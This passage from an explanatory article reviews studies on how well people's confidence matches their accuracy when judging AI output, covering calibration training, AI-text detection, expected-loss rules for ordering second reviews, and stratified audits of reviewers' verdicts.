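With only one text from each source, the difference could come from those particular comments rather than from the models. The comparison also averages everyone's confidence, so it doesn't show that people who mistook o1's comment for a person's were more confident than those who identified it correctly. Still, the writing itself probably contained enough evidence to tell the sources apart. Zaitsu and colleagues trained a statistical classifier on features such as function words and punctuation, and it sorted 450 similar texts with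 99.8% accuracy. Readers mostly mentioned general impressions of phrasing, and their confidence seems to have come from these.

### Forgetting which ideas came from an AI

People can also be wrong about the origin of their own work. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people thought of ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether each idea and each sentence was their own or came with AI support. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

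The table shows how well they remembered where the ideas came from. The last column gives the correlation between confidence and being right.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Mean confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92% | 85 | 0.23 |
| AI | AI | 79% | 79 | 0.23 |
| Own | AI | 64% | 80 | 0.00 |
| AI | Own | 38% | 80 | −0.09 |

When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as their own. They probably recognised the sentence as theirs and assumed the idea was too. Their confidence barely reflected this error, as it was only five points lower than for work they had done alone, and they were slightly less sure when they were right than when they were wrong.

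Across all the ideas, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.12, so confidence accounted for about 1% of the variation in whether people were right. For sentences, the correlation was 0.22, and confidence accounted for about 5% of the variation. Participants also overestimated how many items they had got right, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

The confidence scale ran from "very unsure" to "very sure" and didn't use probabilities, so the gap between 80 and 38% is only a rough measure of overconfidence. The low correlations don't depend on the scale using probabilities, and they matter wherever people have to declare their use of AI from memory. Zindulka and colleagues mention journals and courts that ask for such declarations, sometimes months after the work. An author who rewrote a chatbot's suggestions in her own words could sincerely declare that the ideas were hers,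 but her certainty would be almost no evidence that they were.

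## Improving calibration and deciding how much weight confidence gets

A manager who finds that a reviewer is overconfident can train her to rate her confidence more accurately or adjust her ratings based on her record. Training is better if it works, because a reviewer who senses that she may be wrong can go back and check. But the evidence on training is mixed, while adjusting the ratings requires only enough past verdicts known to be right or wrong.

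### Arguing against yourself, betting and feedback

After linking poor calibration to worse final decisions, Ma and colleagues tested three ways to improve calibration. Their participants guessed incomes rather than reviewing AI output, but the methods would be easy to adapt for someone checking AI-written functions.

In one method, the reviewer argues against her own verdict before rating her confidence. She has to say what in the function suggests the opposite verdict, and why she would most likely be wrong if she were.

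Another method has the reviewer express her confidence as a bet. She starts with 200 coins, worth a dollar in total, and can stake up to ten on each verdict. She wins her stake if she is right and loses it if she is wrong. She doesn't see her balance during the task, because it would show her which verdicts were right.

With feedback, she first judges 20 practice functions. After each one she learns the right answer and whether her confidence was too high, too low or about right. A report then compares her average confidence with her accuracy and shows her reliability diagram. After that she starts the real work, without feedback.

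The researchers randomly assigned 241 people to one of these methods or to none. Everyone guessed 10 incomes as a warm-up and then 20 more, without an AI.

| Method | Calibration error, compared with no method | Accuracy, compared with no method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing against yourself | Lower | Higher | More mental effort |
| Betting | No clear difference | Higher | Needs a reward |
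| Feedback | Lower | Higher | 20 extra cases with known answers |

People who had to argue against themselves found the task more complex and demanding than everyone else did, and tended to like it less. Betting and feedback did not make the experience worse.

Accuracy also rose, which can reduce calibration error by itself. If someone stays 75% sure while her accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, her overconfidence falls from 15 points to 10 without her learning anything about her own judgement. The feedback group had also seen 20 more incomes than the others, with the answers, and may have become better at guessing them. Feedback and arguing made confidence match accuracy more closely, but the experiment doesn't show that people got better at noticing when they were wrong.

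Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed because the coins were worth too little, but the rules of the bet were also a problem. Someone who is 60% sure can expect to gain two coins by staking ten but only one by staking five, so she should stake the maximum, just as she would if she were 95% sure. The bet therefore gives her no reason to distinguish between levels of confidence above 50%. Under the Brier score, she would get the best expected score by stating her actual confidence.

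People who had used no calibration method had the least appropriate confidence, but they thought it was more appropriate than people who had argued against themselves or received feedback thought theirs was. A manager therefore can't find out whether training has worked by asking reviewers how well calibrated they feel.

### What feedback changed when people used an AI

In Ma and colleagues' third study, 57 people had the feedback session and 60 did not. Everyone then did the task from the first study, guessing 20 incomes with the help of an AI that showed its confidence. The AI was right on 15 of the 20.

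The feedback group had a lower calibration error and made more accurate final decisions. They showed less under-reliance on the AI, meaning they made fewer wrong decisions when it was right. But they over-relied on it about as much as the others, so feedback did not detectably help them resist wrong advice. This is disappointing for people who review AI output, because their main job is to catch its mistakes.

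Even the improvement in under-reliance may have had little to do with how people used the AI. Before seeing the AI's answers, the feedback group was already right 78% of the time, more often than either the other group or the AI. People who start with more right answers will also finish with more, however they treat advice. In cases where someone's first answer differed from the AI's, feedback made no clear difference to how often the final decision was right.

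Feedback did make people more likely, when they disagreed with the AI, to go with whichever of the two was more confident. This is sensible if both are calibrated, but it fails whenever the AI is confidently wrong, or right but unsure. The researchers had chosen cases on which the AI was well calibrated overall. It was right on nine of its ten high-confidence predictions and six of its ten low-confidence ones. Yet its confidence was still misleading on seven cases, the one confident mistake and the six right answers it was unsure about. On cases like these, people with feedback made more errors than people without it, but they made fewer on the rest.

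### Whether the improvement carries over to new cases

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, used the same income task and a similar form of feedback. Their first study defined a well-calibrated person as someone whose average confidence is within five percentage points of their accuracy. Of 128 participants who judged 20 cases with feedback after each, 116 were overconfident by this standard, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident.

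Twenty cases are too few to label individuals this way. A person who is 65% sure and whose true accuracy is 65% would land outside the five-point band nearly half the time by chance. But chance would put as many people below the band as above it, so it can't explain a ratio of 116 to one.

In the second study, 159 people judged the 20 cases with feedback, then received a full report showing whether they were overconfident. They then judged 20 new cases without feedback, in three groups of 53. One group had no AI, one saw an AI's answer after giving their own, and one received AI help that varied with how confident and accurate they had been.

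| Group | Accuracy with feedback | Accuracy on new cases | Overconfident with feedback | Overconfident on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 60% | 42 | 44 |
| AI answer after their own | 63% | 70% | 49 | 25 |
| AI help that varied | 61% | 67% | 49 | 34 |

People who had just learned that they were overconfident stayed overconfident when they worked without an AI. The other two groups improved, but Cau and Spano attribute this to people copying the AI's answers and confidence rather than assessing its advice. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 cases and well calibrated, so anyone who copied both would have looked well calibrated too. A reviewer can't improve by copying the AI, because her job is to find the cases where it shouldn't be copied.

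This does not flatly contradict the results of Ma and colleagues, who compared people with and without feedback. In the later study everyone received feedback, and the researchers compared the practice cases with new ones. If feedback starts to help after a few cases, the practice scores already include some of the benefit. The new cases may also have been harder, though the researchers chose both sets by the same rules. The study does establish that most people can remain overconfident after a single session of feedback.

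Personality was also a weak predictor of accuracy and calibration. People who enjoy demanding thought gave higher estimates of their own accuracy but were no more accurate. People who said they weigh evidence against their own views were somewhat more accurate on the new cases, though not clearly better calibrated.

### Learning to recognise AI text

Feedback had a larger effect on a task where people start out with mistaken beliefs. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts that continued the same passage, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. Participants said which text was easier to read and which one a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. About half learned after each pair whether they were right.

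People who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. The feedback group's odds of a right answer also rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group did not improve.

Feedback seems to have helped because it gave people a reason to abandon a rule that wasn't working. Most people began by expecting the more readable text to be the human one, but they found GPT-4o's text more readable about 70% of the time. Some participants without feedback applied such rules so consistently that they were wrong on most pairs.

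Feedback also changed how people's confidence related to their accuracy. Without feedback, each additional point of confidence was associated with 13% lower odds of being right, and people who chose 7 were right less than half the time. With feedback, each point was associated with 9% higher odds, though the plausible range runs from 1% lower to 21% higher. The difference between the groups is too large to be chance. Feedback therefore stopped confidence from being misleading, but the study doesn't firmly establish that it made confidence informative. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, at 4.2 and 4.3, so feedback didn't simply make people less confident.

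How often participants used AI made a negligible difference to their accuracy, with or without feedback. This fits the earlier evidence that people learn little from exposure unless they find out when they were wrong.

Milička and colleagues measured learning during a single session, with texts from one model. They did not test whether it lasted a week or carried over to a newer model. Participants also judged who wrote a text, not whether it was correct. Feedback might correct a reviewer's mistaken beliefs about faulty output just as readily, but only if she holds some that a few dozen examples can disprove.

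### Lessons about AI

Several studies have tried teaching people about AI, which is cheaper than giving each person feedback. The studies had different aims, so their results are hard to compare.

He and colleagues (2023) used a tutorial to correct people's inflated opinions of their own ability. Ma and colleagues point out that this addresses a person's view of her overall performance on the task, whereas deciding whether to accept a particular answer requires a judgement about that answer. A reviewer could learn from a tutorial that she misses a third of faulty functions and still not know which ones. Ma and colleagues also cite He's findings when arguing that self-confidence and reliance have no simple relationship.

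Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short-term AI literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* reports better results from a two-hour workshop at a French school. It cites Puppart and Aru's work among school studies that are often exploratory, small or without a comparison group.

The workshop explained how language models produce text and why they can be wrong, but its practical part was mostly about how to use them. In small groups, students looked at a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 76 students who had attended and 40 who had not solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and nobody told the students that half of these prompts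 left out important information.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a prompt that lacked information | 59% | 28% |
| Mean final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop evidently changed what students did. Their verdicts on whether the chatbot's answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt contained the information it needed, as they should. But the students were not clearly better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones (d′ was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, p = 0.15), so part of the change may have been that they became more willing to question any prompt.

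Timetables determined which classes attended, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and 27 students who had attended were absent for the test. The researchers also did not measure calibration.

The workshop and the short lesson differed in both what they taught and what they measured. Students can spend an afternoon practising habits such as rejecting a vague prompt or asking another question, but to reject a wrong answer that looks right they often need knowledge of the subject, which no lesson about AI supplies. A company that wants reviewers to run the function on an awkward case before approving it should therefore have them practise this, but shouldn't assume that the practice will correct their confidence ratings.

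### When to pay for a second review

If training leaves a reviewer overconfident, a manager can still use her confidence ratings after correcting them. The reviewer in the 100-answer example was right 70% of the time when she said she was 90% confident. Suppose that a wrong verdict leads to 10 hours of repair work, and that a second review that settles the matter takes 2 hours.

expected loss without a second review = (1 − probability that the verdict is right) × cost of a wrong verdict

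| Her "90%" | Chance that she is wrong | Expected loss | Cost of second review | Order one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At face value | 10% | 1 | 2 | No |
| Corrected | 30% | 3 | 2 | Yes |

Accepting all 60 of her verdicts at this level would lose 180 on average, while reviewing them all again would cost 120.

The general rule is to order a second review when the corrected probability is below this threshold:

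threshold = 1 − cost of second review / cost of a wrong verdict

Here the threshold is 1 − 2/10, or 80%. Based on her record, her true accuracy when she says "90%" is between about 58% and 82%. A second review is therefore very likely worthwhile, but a few more scored verdicts would make the decision safer.

Her "60%" verdicts, which are right 60% of the time, also fall below the threshold. At these costs, the manager should have all her work checked, however confident she is. Her confidence would matter if a second review cost 3.5, because the manager would then recheck the "60%" verdicts, which lose 4 each on average, but not the "90%" ones, which lose 3.

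The rule assumes that the second review always reaches the correct verdict. If it catches only some of her wrong verdicts, it prevents only that share of the loss. A review that costs 2 and could save at most 3 must catch at least two thirds of them to break even. A second programmer reading the same code may not catch that many. Nine in ten accepted the faulty assertion for *common*, so a second programmer would probably have agreed with the first, whereas one well-chosen test would have exposed the fault.

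Mistaken acceptances and mistaken rejections usually lead to different losses, so they need separate calculations. Take a reviewer who is right in 74% of her acceptances and 42% of her rejections, and suppose the loss is 20 for letting a fault through, 3 for throwing away good work and 2 for a second review. Her acceptances then have an expected loss of 5.2 each, and her rejections about 1.7. Her manager should recheck the acceptances, because their expected loss is greater than that of a second review, and let the rejections stand, even though they are more often wrong.

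### When two reviewers disagree

A natural way to settle a disagreement between two reviewers is to follow the more confident one, a method called maximum confidence slating. Cau and Spano trace it to studies of pairs of people, including one by Koriat (2012). They summarize this research as showing that pairs do better when each member is better calibrated, and that the method does harm when the members differ greatly in ability. They therefore used it only for participants who were well calibrated after practice. Only three of the 53 people in the group where they tried this qualified, which was too few to test the method.

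The method works when the same figure means the same thing from both people. Suppose one reviewer says 90% and is right 70% of the time at that level, while her colleague says 80% and is right 80% of the time. She is the surer of the two, but he is the one to follow. If their mistakes are independent, he will be right in about 63% of such disagreements:

probability that he is right = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

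That still leaves a 37% chance of error, so if a wrong verdict costs 10, the expected loss is 3.7. Paying 2 for a review that settles the matter is better than following either of them. If a wrong verdict cost only 4, the expected loss would be about 1.5, less than the price of the review, and the manager could simply follow the colleague.

Correcting the ratings does not help with items that mislead nearly everyone. People who judge by a popular but mistaken rule will be surest when the rule gives a clear answer, so the surer person is more likely to be wrong. In the study by Milička and colleagues, participants who had no feedback judged this way, and their most confident answers were wrong more than half the time. Choosing the surer of any two participants would often have meant choosing the one with the firmer misconception. The same may have been true of the FLUX images that people confidently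 took for photographs.

A manager can't tell from the ratings alone that an item is of this kind, but she can check past results to see whether more confident verdicts were right more often on similar work. If they weren't, she should settle disagreements with a test, or at least ask each reviewer what they checked.

### Checking verdicts at each confidence level

All of this depends on knowing how often a reviewer is right at each level of confidence. A manager can learn this partly from seeded errors and partly by checking a sample of ordinary verdicts. The sample needs to include verdicts the reviewer was confident about, because checking only the ones she was unsure about would never reveal, for example, that she is right 70% of the time when she says she is 90% sure.

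In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) address the similar problem of estimating how often an AI model is right without checking all its answers. They sort the answers into groups by the model's stated confidence, check a random sample from each group, and weight each group's result by its size. The confidence ratings don't have to be calibrated, because the method uses them only to group the answers.

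They tested it by simulating 5,000 audits of each kind on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, 80.5% of which the model got right. With 200 answers checked, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from each group, but 2.5 points when they checked each group in proportion to its size. The model had given most of its answers with high confidence, so when they checked equal numbers, most of the checked answers came from groups that hardly affected the total.

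The same method works with a reviewer's verdicts in place of the model's answers. Suppose she gave 1,000 verdicts last month and the manager can check only 100.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Checked | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 75% | 150 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 60% | 50 | 5 | 3 | 60% |

estimated accuracy = 0.80 × 75% + 0.15 × 67% + 0.05 × 60% = 73%

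Her average confidence was 86%, so she is overconfident by about 13 points. The estimate of her accuracy has a margin of error of about 9 points. It would have been about 12 if the manager had checked equal numbers from each group.

Proportional samples are best for estimating overall accuracy, but they give little information about rare ratings. Three correct verdicts out of five can't show what "60%" means, because the margin of error is more than 40 points. Choi and colleagues merge neighbouring groups until each contains at least 25 answers. A manager could do the same, or check extra verdicts at the confidence level that matters for a decision. If the samples are no longer proportional, she has to weight each group's accuracy by its share of all verdicts to estimate overall accuracy. An unweighted average of the three shares in the table would give 67%, which is too low because it counts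 her 50 least confident verdicts as heavily as her 800 most confident ones.

The person checking the verdicts can also be wrong. The researchers' correction for this uses the rates at which the checker marks right verdicts and wrong verdicts as right.

true share right = (share marked right − wrong verdicts marked right) / (right verdicts marked right − wrong verdicts marked right)

Suppose the checker marks 98% of the reviewer's right verdicts as right, but also 30% of her wrong ones, because he overlooks many of the same faults. If she is right 70% of the time, he will mark about 78% of her verdicts as right. The correction recovers the true figure, (0.776 − 0.30) / (0.98 − 0.30) = 0.70, but only if the manager has already measured the 98% and 30% rates by testing the checker on items with known answers.

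Having an AI do the checking rarely saves much human work, because people first have to measure the AI's error rates. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and answering model. Using the AI judge would have required fewer human checks than an equally precise direct audit in only six pairs, and in none on a harder set of questions with images. On that harder set, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the right answers but also 40% of the wrong ones.

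The researchers simulated their audits with multiple-choice questions whose answers they already had, and did not try the method on people. Unlike a stored set of answers, a reviewer gets tired, learns, and may take more care if she knows an audit is coming. An audit's result describes the month the sample came from, and the manager has to judge how far it applies to the next one.

### A procedure for a team

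1. Mix output known to be correct, and seeded errors like the tool's own, into each reviewer's ordinary work. Collect a verdict and a probability for every item before giving any feedback.
2. Score each reviewer on accuracy, overconfidence and the share of faulty items caught, keeping acceptances and rejections apart. If the round contained more faults than normal work does, weight the results to match the usual mix. Add a random sample of ordinary verdicts from each confidence level.
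3. Replace each stated confidence with the share of verdicts at that level that were right, check that the correction holds for new verdicts, and compare the corrected figure with the threshold for a second review. Where a reviewer has few verdicts at some level, combine her record with the team's. For example, the manager could count the team's average of 70% as 20 extra verdicts, so that three right out of five becomes (3 + 14) / 25, or 68%.
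4. Show reviewers their results, including the faults they missed, and then score them again. A reviewer who learns that her "90%" means 70% may start saying 70%, and the old correction would then push her figure down a second time.
5. Start again when the tool changes, or when the team begins using it for a different kind of work. A new model may make fewer mistakes but hide them better, and a record of catching the old model's errors can't show whether the reviewer will notice the new ones. Until there are enough new results, treat her "90%" as unproven and order second reviews wherever a mistake would be expensive.
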